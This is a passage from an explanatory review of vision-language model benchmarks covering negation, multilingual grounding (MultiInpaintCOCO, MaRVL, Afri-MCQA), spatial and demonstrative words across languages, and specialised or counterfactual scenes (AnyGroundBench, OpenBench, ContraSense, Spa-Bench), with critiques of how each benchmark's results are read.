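| Captions with negation, plus multiple-choice items | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

Training on captions with negation raised the score on negated searches by 9.8 points, but ordinary captions had already raised it by 6.5. Adding multiple-choice items then raised the multiple-choice score by 7.1 points and lowered the score on negated searches by 5.9. This suggests that those items did not mainly teach the model what "no" means, because that should have raised both scores.

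CoN-CLIP, an earlier model trained on negated captions, is a more extreme case. According to Vu and Sheshappanavar, it scored 99.7% on new captions of the kind it had trained on. But Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives nearly the same vector to all negated captions, whatever object they mention. It had apparently learned to detect negation without learning to identify what was negated.

A model can also do well on the multiple-choice test without learning negation. *Negation Through Affirmation* (2026) left a version of CLIP unchanged and used a separate program to split each caption into its affirmed and negated parts. CLIP then scored the two parts separately, and the combined system reached 82.4% on the COCO items.

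A better experiment on counting would train copies of one model on the same photographs and questions. One copy would get the correct counts, and another would get the same counts shuffled among the questions. Any gain from the shuffled counts would come from learning the question format and the usual range of answers, not from learning to count. The experiment should then test both copies on edited pictures like CounterCount's and in formats they hadn't trained on, such as choosing between two captions or pointing at each object. A model that had learned to count should improve on all of these tests.

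### What this means for building benchmarks

A benchmark made from ordinary captions inherits their omissions. When captions do give a count, for example, the number is usually "two".

The examples that appear are also unusual, because people mention what surprises them. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that 32% of the negations in Flickr30k's captions are about people without shirts. A negation test built from those captions would largely test whether a model associates "without a shirt" with a bare chest, which it could learn as a fixed phrase.

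Missing information also makes answers harder to mark. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that many COCO photographs fit a query such as a clean kitchen with no person, but the benchmark accepts only the photograph the query was written from. They instead used Qwen3-VL to check whether the first photograph returned fitted the query and lacked the object it excluded. On this measure, CLIP scored 40.3%, and the version trained on millions of negated captions scored only 43.8%.

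Items written from templates cover what captions leave out, but they contain sentences that people hardly ever write, such as "a photo of a car that is not blue". Asking annotators to mention things they would normally leave out produces sentences in their own words, although an annotator who has to mention something absent may pick something nobody would ask about.

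## MultiInpaintCOCO: the same photographs in fourteen languages

Nearly all the tests described so far use English captions and questions. A model that passes them may still fail people who speak other languages, for at least three reasons. It may read their language badly. Their language may divide a scene differently from English, so an answer translated from English is wrong. And they may photograph dishes, clothes and festivals that the model has rarely seen. A single "multilingual" score can mix these three causes of failure.

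*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) mainly tests reading. It keeps the photographs and the meaning of the captions fixed and changes only the language.

### One changed detail

The items come from InpaintCOCO, an English test introduced in *Enhancing Conceptual Understanding in Multimodal Contrastive Learning through Hard Negative Samples* (2024). The test's developers made each item by changing a key word in a COCO caption and having an image generator repaint the matching part of the photograph. In one item, a man feeds an elephant over a fence in the original and a giraffe in the edited copy. Everything else stays the same, so a model has to connect the changed word to the changed detail.

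Manea and colleagues reviewed all 1,260 items, corrected inaccurate captions, and dropped items with visible editing marks or changes too slight to need a new caption. That left 953 items. They then machine-translated the captions into 13 more languages, and a native speaker of each language corrected the translations.

As with Winoground's group score, a model gets credit for an item only if it picks the right caption for each picture and the right picture for each caption. Chance for a contrastive model is again 16.7%. The order of the options can affect a generative model's answers, so the model answers each of the four questions in both orders and must be right all eight times. Random guessing would achieve this on 1/256 of items, or 0.4%.

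The table gives strict accuracy in percent. SigLIP 2 Large and MEXMA-SigLIP 2 are contrastive models, and the last column averages all 12 models in the study.

| Language | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 12B | SigLIP 2 Large | MEXMA-SigLIP 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.3 | 56.9 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 69.8 | 61.0 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 59.9 |
| German | 70.0 | 58.1 | 70.9 | 68.7 | 58.1 |
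| Italian | 70.5 | 58.0 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| Ukrainian | 67.7 | 59.4 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| Greek | 70.5 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Vietnamese | 68.5 | 59.9 | 66.8 | 65.4 | 55.9 |
| Arabic | 67.7 | 58.1 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 55.4 |
| Romanian | 67.8 | 57.0 | 63.9 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| Hindi | 69.5 | 52.3 | 61.7 | 68.4 | 53.2 |
| Czech | 65.4 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 66.8 | 52.7 |
| Slovak | 62.3 | 47.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 50.8 |
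| Japanese | 68.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| Azerbaijani | 50.4 | 42.5 | 39.7 | 65.7 | 36.4 |

Each model's score has a margin of error of about three points. All 12 models are open and have at most about 12 billion parameters, so the table does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Across all languages, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 67.2% and MEXMA-SigLIP 2 averaged 66.8%, but correcting for their different chance levels gives 67% and 60%.

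The last column includes Jina VL, a small generative model that scored 1.6% overall. It almost never passed the two-picture questions, even in English, so its failure has little to do with reading other languages.

Azerbaijani is the hardest language for most models. FineWeb2, a large collection of web text, has 29 gigabytes of Azerbaijani and 6,400 of Russian. Across the 14 languages, strict accuracy has an average correlation of 0.56 with the amount of web text and 0.46 with similarity to English. Manea and colleagues conclude that the amount of text matters more, but with only 14 languages, a difference of 0.10 is not enough to establish that.

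### How much of the gap comes from translation

Manea and colleagues warn that people who correct a machine translation tend to keep its structure, so the captions may be grammatical but stiff. They did not measure the quality of the translations, and they assume that low scores reflect the models. Each corrector had 1,906 captions to check, and most reported spending six hours on them, or about 11 seconds per caption. (The researchers had told them to expect six hours, so the reports may be inexact.)

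Unintended differences between captions can remain, as the fence item shows. Its English captions differ only in the animal, but the Azerbaijani ones also use two different verbs for "feed" and two forms of the word for "over", one of which means "on top of".

Even so, bad translation can't explain most of the drop in Azerbaijani. MEXMA-SigLIP 2, which has a different text encoder from the SigLIP 2 models, scored 65.7% in Azerbaijani and 67.8% in English. It could not have done so if most of the captions were faulty. SigLIP 2 Large scored only 39.7% on the same captions, so most of its loss must come from how it processes Azerbaijani. The Japanese captions also seem sound, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored within four points of its English result with them.

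In another experiment, models saw a picture with a true caption in one language and a false one in another. They tended to favour the English caption even when it was false. Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English, and Qwen3-VL-8B had almost none. One of the items with the most errors of this kind contrasts "a small bird" with "a tiny bird", a distinction that is less clear in the other languages. When the two captions came from randomly paired items, the models were right 98.2% of the time, so the preference for English matters mainly when the captions are close in meaning.

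The photographs also limit what the results show. COCO mostly shows North American scenes, so a high score in Hindi means a model can match Hindi sentences to those scenes. It may do worse on a photograph of an Indian market.

### Left, right and in front in other languages

A translated test works only if each caption has an equivalent that is true of the same picture. Captions with spatial words may not have one. A ball has no front of its own, so speakers assign it a front based on where the viewer stands, and languages differ in how they do this. Suppose a viewer looks at a blue ball, and a red ball lies either nearer to the viewer or beside the blue one, on the viewer's right.

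| Language | How speakers usually assign directions to the blue ball | Red ball nearer the viewer | Red ball on the viewer's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | It faces the viewer but keeps the viewer's left and right | In front | To the right |
| Hausa | It faces the same way as the viewer | Behind | To the right |
| Tamil | It faces the viewer, as another person would | In front | To the left |

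*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* tested whether GPT-4o follows these conventions by asking it in 109 languages whether, for example, a ball was in front of a car, without stating a viewpoint. The researchers measured how far its probability of answering "yes" was from what each convention predicts, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement. In Tamil and Hausa, GPT-4o's answers were closer to the English convention than to the language's own. The error for Tamil was 40.4 under the English convention and 55.2 under the Tamil one, and for Hausa it was 41.0 and 53.0.

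The result covers one model from 2024, and the questions were machine translations. The conventions are also only preferences, since Hausa speakers can use "in front" in the English way, though they do so less often. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from training, because multilingual models learn largely from machine-translated captions. (Translating foreign captions into English did not improve CLIP's spatial scores either.)

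A Tamil translation of What'sUp that kept the English answer key could therefore reward the wrong behaviour. A model that followed English conventions would get full marks, while one that had learned from Tamil speakers could be marked wrong on every left-right question.

What'sUp can't be translated into some languages. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian language, use only fixed directions such as north and south. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a text-only test in eight languages, illustrates this kind of description in English with "The cup is to the north on the kitchen counter." A close-up of a mug and a plate doesn't show which way is north, so a model couldn't check a translation of any of the four captions against the picture.

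### "This" and "that"

Words for "this" and "that", called demonstratives, depend on where the speaker is. Some languages have two and others have three.

| Language | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | this | – | that |
| Chinese | zhè ge | – | nà ge |
| Japanese | kono | sono | ano |
| Korean | i | geu | jeo |

The middle words differ across languages. Japanese *sono* refers to things near the listener, while Spanish *ese* refers to a place between the speaker and the listener. At intermediate distances, Japanese speakers tend to say *sono*, but Korean speakers prefer their far word, *jeo*.

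In *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on these words. They made 60 computer-generated pictures, each showing a coloured shape on a disk placed 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres away on a long desk. The model had to describe the shape in three words, such as "this red circle". The researchers compared the probability it gave to each demonstrative with the choices of native speakers in a 2023 study with about 30 participants per language.

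Speakers don't all choose the same word, so the test has no single right answer. The score is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution *P* and the human distribution *Q*:

distance = √((*D*(*P*, *M*) + *D*(*Q*, *M*)) / 2)

Here *M* is the average of the two distributions, and *D* measures how much each one differs from that average. The result is 0 if the model chooses each word as often as people do, and 1 if they never choose the same word. The table shows the average result over the three positions of the disk.

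| | Japanese | Korean | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| All words equally likely | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B in English and Qwen3-VL-32B in Chinese matched people's word choices more closely than a baseline that gave every word the same probability. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, did not do so in any language. In Japanese, people switched from *kono* to *sono* to *ano* as the disk got farther away. Qwen3-VL-32B ranked *kono* highest at every distance, and the other three models always ranked *sono* highest.

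The evidence is thin, because Watanabe and colleagues used one prompt and counted only the pictures in which a model named the colour and shape correctly. That left 12 to 50 pictures for each model and language. The pictures also show no listener, and whether the disk is near the listener matters for *sono*.

The English prompt limited the model to "this" or "that", and the machine translations into Japanese and Korean also allowed only two words. Both languages have three, so the researchers added the third by hand. Otherwise, the test would have ruled out *sono*, the word Japanese speakers choose most often at the middle distance.

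### Plurals and missing pronouns

Grammar also affects counting and coreference items. Japanese nouns usually have the same singular and plural form, so readers can't tell from the Japanese caption of the fence item how many elephants there are. The Azerbaijani caption uses *bir*, which means both "a" and "one".

A foil that changes "a dog" to "dogs" may not work in Japanese, because both captions can have the same translation. The translator can add a number to distinguish them, but then the item tests a number word instead of a plural. Ordinary counting items translate better, though they may lose some clues. "There is one dog" and "there are two dogs" differ in the verb, the number and the noun, while their Japanese equivalents can differ only in the number.

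Pronouns cause more trouble. Grambank's *Feature GB522*, an entry in a database of grammars, uses the term "pro-drop" for languages whose speakers can leave out the subject when the context makes it clear. English is unusual in requiring a subject pronoun in such sentences. Of the 711 languages listed in Dryer's *Expression of Pronominal Subjects*, only 82 require a separate pronoun in the subject's place, and 437 mark the subject on the verb.

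Italian is one of the languages that mark the subject on the verb. VALSE's question "Is she wearing a helmet?" becomes *Indossa un casco?*, which has no pronoun and could also mean "Is he wearing a helmet?" If the picture shows a man and a woman, an Italian reader can't tell which of them the question is about. The translator could add *lei* ("she"), but the question would then seem to contrast her with someone else. A model could score lower in Italian because the question contains less information, even if it resolves references equally well in both languages.

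### Photographs that native speakers chose

Researchers who want to test models on familiar scenes have to start with the people who know those scenes. Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) did this for Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*. Their benchmark, MaRVL, was an early attempt to let speakers decide what a test should depict.

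Five native speakers of each language named common, concrete things from their culture in 18 fields, such as musical instruments. Other native speakers found photographs of them. The Tamil concepts include *jallikattu*, a bull-taming event. About a fifth of all the concepts are missing from WordNet, the English word database that supplied ImageNet's categories.

Each item has two photographs and a statement that is true or false of the pair. The writers saw four pairs at a time and wrote a statement that was true of two and false of the other two, so a model that reads only the text can't score above 50%. People averaged 96.0%.

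Liu and colleagues also separated the effect of the language from the effect of the scenes. They tested two multilingual models, mUNITER and xUNITER, on Chinese MaRVL items and on NLVR2, an English benchmark with the same task. Translators put a sample of the NLVR2 statements into Chinese and the MaRVL statements into English. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Photographs and statements | Language of the test | mUNITER | xUNITER |
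|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | English (original) | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| NLVR2 | Chinese (translated) | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| MaRVL | English (translated) | 61.3 | 64.4 |
| MaRVL | Chinese (original) | 56.8 | 55.0 |

Switching NLVR2 to Chinese lowered the models' accuracy by 16 points. Using the Chinese scenes with English statements lowered it by 9 to 11 points. Both changes together lowered it by 15 to 18 points, hardly more than the change of language alone, because the models were already so close to 50% in Chinese that unfamiliar scenes could not lower their accuracy much further. A test of how familiar scenes are to a model is therefore informative only if the model can read the language.

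The drop of 9 to 11 points may also overstate the effect of culture. Both models were trained on NLVR2's training items, so any new dataset would probably have lowered their scores somewhat.

Later models do much better on MaRVL. *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge* (2025) reports that CulturalPangea-7B scores 80.3% across the five languages, ranging from 73.2% in Tamil to 85.4% in Turkish. It scores 89.0% in English. Molmo-7B-D, one of the stronger open models on English spatial and counting tests, scored 49.6% in both Tamil and Swahili, which is no better than guessing.

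### A successor in African languages

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to 15 African languages. Native speakers living in the countries concerned wrote about 7,500 questions, using their own photographs where possible. Each question has four options and appears in both the African language and English, so a model can be tested in both languages on the same picture.

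The open models did better in English than in the local language. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, did about equally well in both. All the models did much worse without answer options, even in English, so reading the local language was not their only problem. They may not have known the dish or garment in the picture, or what people call it. Afri-MCQA depends more on this kind of knowledge than MaRVL does, so a low score on Afri-MCQA is weaker evidence of poor grounding.

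Qwen3-VL-8B had the best average on MultiInpaintCOCO, but *DiM3* (2026) reports that it scored 38.3% on Afri-MCQA, where guessing would get 25%. The two benchmarks share only English and have different tasks, so the gap can't be attributed to unfamiliar scenes alone.

*DiM3* merged what AfriqueQwen-8B, a text-only model adapted to African languages, had learned into Qwen3-VL-8B's language model. The visual part was left unchanged and no new pictures were added. The average rose to 45.2%, and the score in Kinyarwanda rose from 46.0% to 64.5%, although Sesotho fell from 32.3% to 27.7%. Some of the original failure must therefore lie in the language model, which may have misread the questions or lacked facts that it could learn from text.

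### Translated tests and locally written ones

A translated test gives every language the same items, so a model's lower score in Azerbaijani can't come from harder photographs. It can still come from the translation, and the test keeps English distinctions and mostly North American scenes. A locally written test avoids these problems but makes languages harder to compare. For example, people scored 98.0% in Tamil and 93.0% in Swahili on MaRVL, so the Swahili items may be harder or contain more mistakes, which could also explain part of a model's lower score in Swahili.

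Having the same items in two languages helps with both problems. If a model passes a locally written item in English but fails it in Hausa, the photograph is unlikely to be the reason. If it fails in both, improving the model's Hausa probably won't be enough. With spatial words, a faithful translation can be false of the same picture, so speakers of each language have to supply the answer key, as they did for "this" and "that".

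## AnyGroundBench and ContraSense: leaving the everyday scene

MaRVL and Afri-MCQA use photographs from other countries, but the scenes are everyday to people who know them. A model that handles such scenes may still fail when the subject is specialised, as in surgery, or when the picture shows something that never happens. It may also answer questions about a scene well but act on it badly.

### Finding an event in specialised video

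*AnyGroundBench* (Otsubo, Fujii et al., 2026) tests 23 VLMs on videos of animals, industrial work, sports, surgery and public-security incidents. Each of the 955 test queries describes an object and an event, such as a mouse scratching its face with its hind paw. The models must say when the event happens, draw boxes around the object in a clip already cut to the event, or do both in the full video.

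The table gives the percentage of correct answers. An answer counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true one, the same overlap measure used for boxes on photographs, is at least 0.3. For time intervals, the measure uses seconds instead of area. For the combined task, the usual measure adds up the box overlap in the frames that are in both the predicted and true intervals, then divides by the number of frames in either.

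| Field | GPT-6 Astra, when | GPT-6 Astra, where | GPT-6 Astra, both | Best model, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 36.3 | 97.5 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Industry | 24.9 | 53.8 | 7.1 | 10.7 |
| Sports | 46.0 | 58.3 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Surgery | 47.7 | 61.7 | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Public security | 76.0 | 93.6 | 18.8 | 28.4 |

Outside the animal videos, all but two of the 11 open models scored below 1% on the combined task.

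Otsubo and colleagues conclude that the strongest models now struggle mainly to combine time and space. But combined scores are low partly because the scoring roughly multiplies the two overlaps, so an answer with a time overlap of 0.5 and a box overlap of 0.5 scores about 0.25 and fails. On the animal videos, GPT-6 Astra averaged 23.3% time overlap in the combined task and 81.9% box overlap in the trimmed clips. Their product, 19.1%, is close to its actual combined average of 17.5%. On the security videos, the product is 29.8% but the actual average was 19.4%, so there the model did perform worse when it had to do both at once.

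### What has to stay the same

These scores don't show that models do worse than on everyday scenes, because the result tables cover only the five specialised fields. An everyday benchmark would use different clips, queries and settings, so a gap between its scores and these could have causes other than the subject matter.

Vocabulary is one source of difficulty. A surgical query such as "Bipolar during gallbladder dissection" names an instrument that few people know. In the mouse videos, touching the face with a forepaw counts as grooming and touching it with a hind paw counts as scratching, so a model could see the paw clearly and still give the wrong answer. Otsubo and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite its own instructions after reading its results on training examples. Its combined score on surgery rose from 4.2% to 21.8% with no change to the model itself, so much of its original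 failure must have come from how it understood the task. The same method lowered its score on public security from 22.8% to 19.2%.

Image quality differs too. The security footage often has low resolution, and some mouse videos are foggy or blurred. To save money, the researchers also limited the newer GPT models to 32 frames per video, each at most 512 pixels on its longer side. In a 47-second animal video, that is about one frame every 1.5 seconds, so a single scratch can fall between two frames.

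Object size and event duration affect performance in any field. Gemini 3.1 Pro generally did better on larger objects and longer events, so small surgical tools would be hard even for a model with good knowledge of surgery.

The task format can also favour one field over another. The security clips last 16 seconds on average and the industrial ones 55. A model that returned the whole clip would be scored correct on timing whenever the event filled at least 30% of it, which is more likely in a short clip. The result tables don't include this baseline, but GPT-6 Astra's timing score on security falls from 76.0% to 16.4% when the required overlap rises from 30% to 70%. Across all models, about one output in ten on the combined task was empty, a refusal or unreadable.

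A fair comparison would give the same models everyday and surgical clips matched for length, resolution and object size. It would also word each query both with the surgical term and in plain words such as "the thin metal tool on the left". If models still did worse on the surgical clips with the plain wording, that would be much better evidence that the subject matter itself causes the difficulty.

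Otsubo and colleagues measured how unusual their material is by turning videos and queries into vectors and comparing their distributions with those of three daily-life datasets. On average, AnyGroundBench was 18% to 27% farther from these datasets than they were from each other. This confirms that the content differs, but not that the difference makes the benchmark harder.

Models' rankings were more consistent across fields than their scores. GPT-6 Astra was best at locating objects in all five fields, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second in four. But Qwen3-VL-4B located 42.0% of the animals and nothing in sports, surgery or public security. Results from one field could therefore help someone choose a model for another, but finding out how often that model will be right requires a test in the new field.

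Training on a few hundred examples can also reduce the difference. Training on the surgical set raised the small model Qwen3-VL-8B's timing score there from 15.7% to 54.2%, above GPT-6 Astra's 47.7%, but Qwen's combined score reached only 3.7%.

### Large gains indoors, small ones outdoors

In *From Indoor to Open World*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether progress on VSI-Bench, which uses videos of rooms, carries over to larger spaces. They recorded videos by pushing a cart with cameras and a laser scanner through campuses, parks, plazas and shopping malls. Their benchmark, OpenBench, has 8,736 questions about these videos. The table compares older and newer models on OpenBench and two indoor tests, VSI-Bench and All-Angles-Bench, which shows a scene from several viewpoints.

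| Older and newer model | VSI-Bench | All-Angles-Bench | OpenBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B → InternVL3.5-4B | 33.5 → 56.6 | 43.2 → 49.0 | 21.7 → 23.7 |
| InternVL2-8B → InternVL3.5-8B | 37.6 → 56.1 | 47.7 → 52.1 | 24.5 → 28.5 |
| InternVL2-40B → InternVL3.5-38B | 37.3 → 61.4 | 50.8 → 53.7 | 22.9 → 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B → Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.9 → 58.4 | 42.7 → 49.2 | 24.2 → 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → Qwen3-VL-8B | 36.8 → 59.4 | 48.5 → 50.9 | 27.1 → 31.2 |
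| Qwen2.5-VL-32B → Qwen3-VL-32B | 37.7 → 61.5 | 54.6 → 55.7 | 30.0 → 32.2 |

The average gain is 23.8 points on VSI-Bench and 2.2 on OpenBench. Wu and colleagues conclude that the spatial ability seen on indoor tests is largely illusory and doesn't transfer outdoors.

All-Angles-Bench suggests a different reading, because it is also an indoor test and the average gain there is only 3.9 points. VSI-Bench is the exception, probably because InternVL3.5's developers had added similar questions to their training data. Brown and colleagues had shown that training on questions made from VSI-Bench's templates can raise a model's score almost as much without the video as with it. The newer models may have learned more about VSI-Bench's questions than about rooms. Wu and colleagues suspect that the gain on All-Angles-Bench is small because the models had no training on its format.

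Correlations between the tests support the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues don't report any, but their scores for these 12 models give 0.38 between VSI-Bench and OpenBench, 0.64 between the two indoor tests (VSI-Bench and All-Angles-Bench), and 0.69 between All-Angles-Bench and OpenBench. An indoor test can therefore correlate with an outdoor one about as strongly as with another indoor one. These figures are rough. With only 12 models from two families, the first correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8.

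VSI-Bench and OpenBench both ask for the distance in metres between two objects, using the same wording. On OpenBench, the newer InternVL models did worse at this task than the older ones, falling from 17.8% to 13.2% at 8 billion parameters and from 19.2% to 7.7% at about 40 billion. Training on rooms could explain the drop if it taught the models that the answer is usually a few metres. OpenBench distances can be much longer, and one question asks about two objects in a mall that are 38 metres apart.

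OpenBench is also hard for people, who averaged 60.3% on a sample of 270 questions, compared with 36.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of its tasks, such as estimating a pedestrian's speed, have no counterpart in VSI-Bench, so a lower score outdoors is partly due to harder questions.

### Furniture of the wrong size

Wu and colleagues ran a smaller but much more controlled experiment. They built 20 computer-generated rooms, then changed the size of some objects, for example by shrinking a bathtub, without changing the layout or the camera's path. They asked 120 questions about each version. The table gives scores in percent, with partial credit for near misses.

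| | Size, normal rooms | Size, altered rooms | Distance, normal rooms | Distance, altered rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.5 | 60.5 | 51.7 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.7 | 29.7 | 37.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 54.5 | 28.3 | 43.0 | 33.0 |

Because so little else changed, the fall in size scores is good evidence that both models largely gave the object's usual size. In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 1.9 metres as the length of a bed built at a third of normal size. It gave the same answer when a real cat was beside the bed for scale.

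The smaller drop on distance doesn't show that the models measured distances, because the layout stayed the same and the usual distance between a bed and a wardrobe was still roughly right.

### Pictures that defy common sense

CounterCount changed one count in an otherwise normal picture. Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, go further with ContraSense, in which whole scenes are odd. GPT-4.1 invented the scenes from a list of 240 kinds of object and five kinds of oddity:

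- an unlikely place, such as a boat in a bathroom
- a wrong property, such as a black banana
- a wrong size, such as a cat towering over buildings
- broken physics, such as a glass of water floating in the air
- a contradictory state, such as a burning ice cube.

An image generator produced 18,000 candidate images. Five people then removed those that didn't match their descriptions and corrected questions that gave away the answer, such as one asking the colour of a green tiger. The final set has 783 images and 4,698 five-option questions, six per image. The six questions cover the objects' kind, colour and number, whether an object is odd, how the two main objects relate, and which description captures the oddity. A model gets credit for an image only if it answers all six correctly.

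For comparison, Lin and colleagues made a set of ordinary images in the same way. The table gives the percentage of images with all six answers right.

| Model | Ordinary images | ContraSense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 81.7 | 37.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2 | 36.9 |
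| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 81.0 | 35.9 |
| People | – | 96.0 |

The benchmark appeared in November 2026, but all eight models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the best score of 60% is weak evidence of how well current models would do. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage on questions it had generated.

The all-six rule makes the gap look large. If a model's mistakes were independent, GPT-4.1's scores would mean it answered about 97.5% of individual questions correctly on ordinary images and 92% on odd ones, compared with over 99% for people. Many of the six questions don't involve the oddity. For example, a model can count the cats in a picture without noticing that one is larger than a house.

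Lin and colleagues therefore also picked out questions whose correct answers are themselves unexpected. GPT-4.1 got 45.0% of these right, compared with 20% for guessing. It scored 71.6% when choosing the description of what was odd, but only 35.0% on questions about colour. A model can evidently recognise that a scene is strange and still report an object's usual colour.

The ordinary images are a flawed control. They have no oddity to identify, so Lin and colleagues replaced the question about the oddity with one about common knowledge. When they swapped the pictures for random noise, the models still got over 95% of these replacement questions right on average, but scored far lower on the ContraSense versions. For ordinary images, the models could therefore usually answer one of the six questions without seeing the image, so the comparison exaggerates how much the odd scenes themselves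 lowered the scores.

### Acting on a description

In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) test five vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. They trained the models on 1,200 demonstrations in which a person steered a small robot arm at a table. The instructions use spatial descriptions or counts, such as "Place the third object from the left in the bowl" or "Leave exactly two objects in the bowl."

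Some tests used combinations missing from the training instructions. For example, the models had learned to pick up an upside-down striped cup, and to move a white cup from instructions that didn't specify its position. In the test, they had to choose the upside-down white cup from two white cups. On 120 of these scenes, the models also received a direct instruction naming the object to move. The table gives the success rate in percent for the three models that completed every test.

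| Model | Familiar combinations | New combinations | New, 120 matched scenes | Same 120 scenes, direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 60.8 | 89.2 |
| π0.5 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 83.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 67.5 | 44.3 | 41.7 | 81.7 |

The arm could usually make the required movement, so movement errors explain only part of the failure. With cups and similar objects, 75 of the 77 failures on new combinations came from picking the wrong one of two objects of the same kind.

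The models did worst at counting. All three failed all 50 of their trials with new combinations, and in 148 of the 150 failures the arm did nothing. When the bowl already held the right number of objects, the correct response was to stay still, and the models succeeded in 80% to 85% of trials. On a test made up only of such cases, they would have appeared able to count. Likewise, when told to place one object beside another, the models succeeded in 75% to 95% of trials if the object was already in place, but in only 5% to 15% if the robot had to move it.

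Tien-Smith and colleagues never asked the models questions about the scenes, so Spa-Bench doesn't measure whether models that answer correctly are more likely to act correctly. A robot that picks up the wrong cup may have misidentified which cup is upside down, or it may have identified the right cup but failed to use that information. Asking "Which cup is upside down?" before each trial would help distinguish these cases, unless training on robot movements had damaged the model's ability to answer. The trials also took place on a single table with at most five candidate objects at a time, so the results don't show how a robot would perform in a kitchen.

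### When everyday scenes are enough

Most people who use a VLM to describe or search their photographs have pictures of homes, streets and meals. For them, a low score on surgery is irrelevant, and a good score on everyday scenes supports exactly the claim they care about. Rare scenes hardly affect their average result. If one photograph in 100 were as odd as those in ContraSense, GPT-4.1's success rate under the all-six rule would be

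0.99 × 86.1 + 0.01 × 60.0 = 85.8%,

compared with 86.1% if there were none.

This defence works only if the claim stays as narrow as the test. The results from the normal rooms support the claim that the model usually gives the right size for furniture in ordinary rooms, but the results from the altered rooms contradict the broader claim that it can measure furniture from video. The test photographs also have to resemble the users' own, and COCO's mostly North American scenes won't resemble many people's photographs. An average is also a poor guide when rare mistakes can cause serious harm. A driver-assistance system may encounter a cow on a motorway only once in years, but it still has to recognise it.
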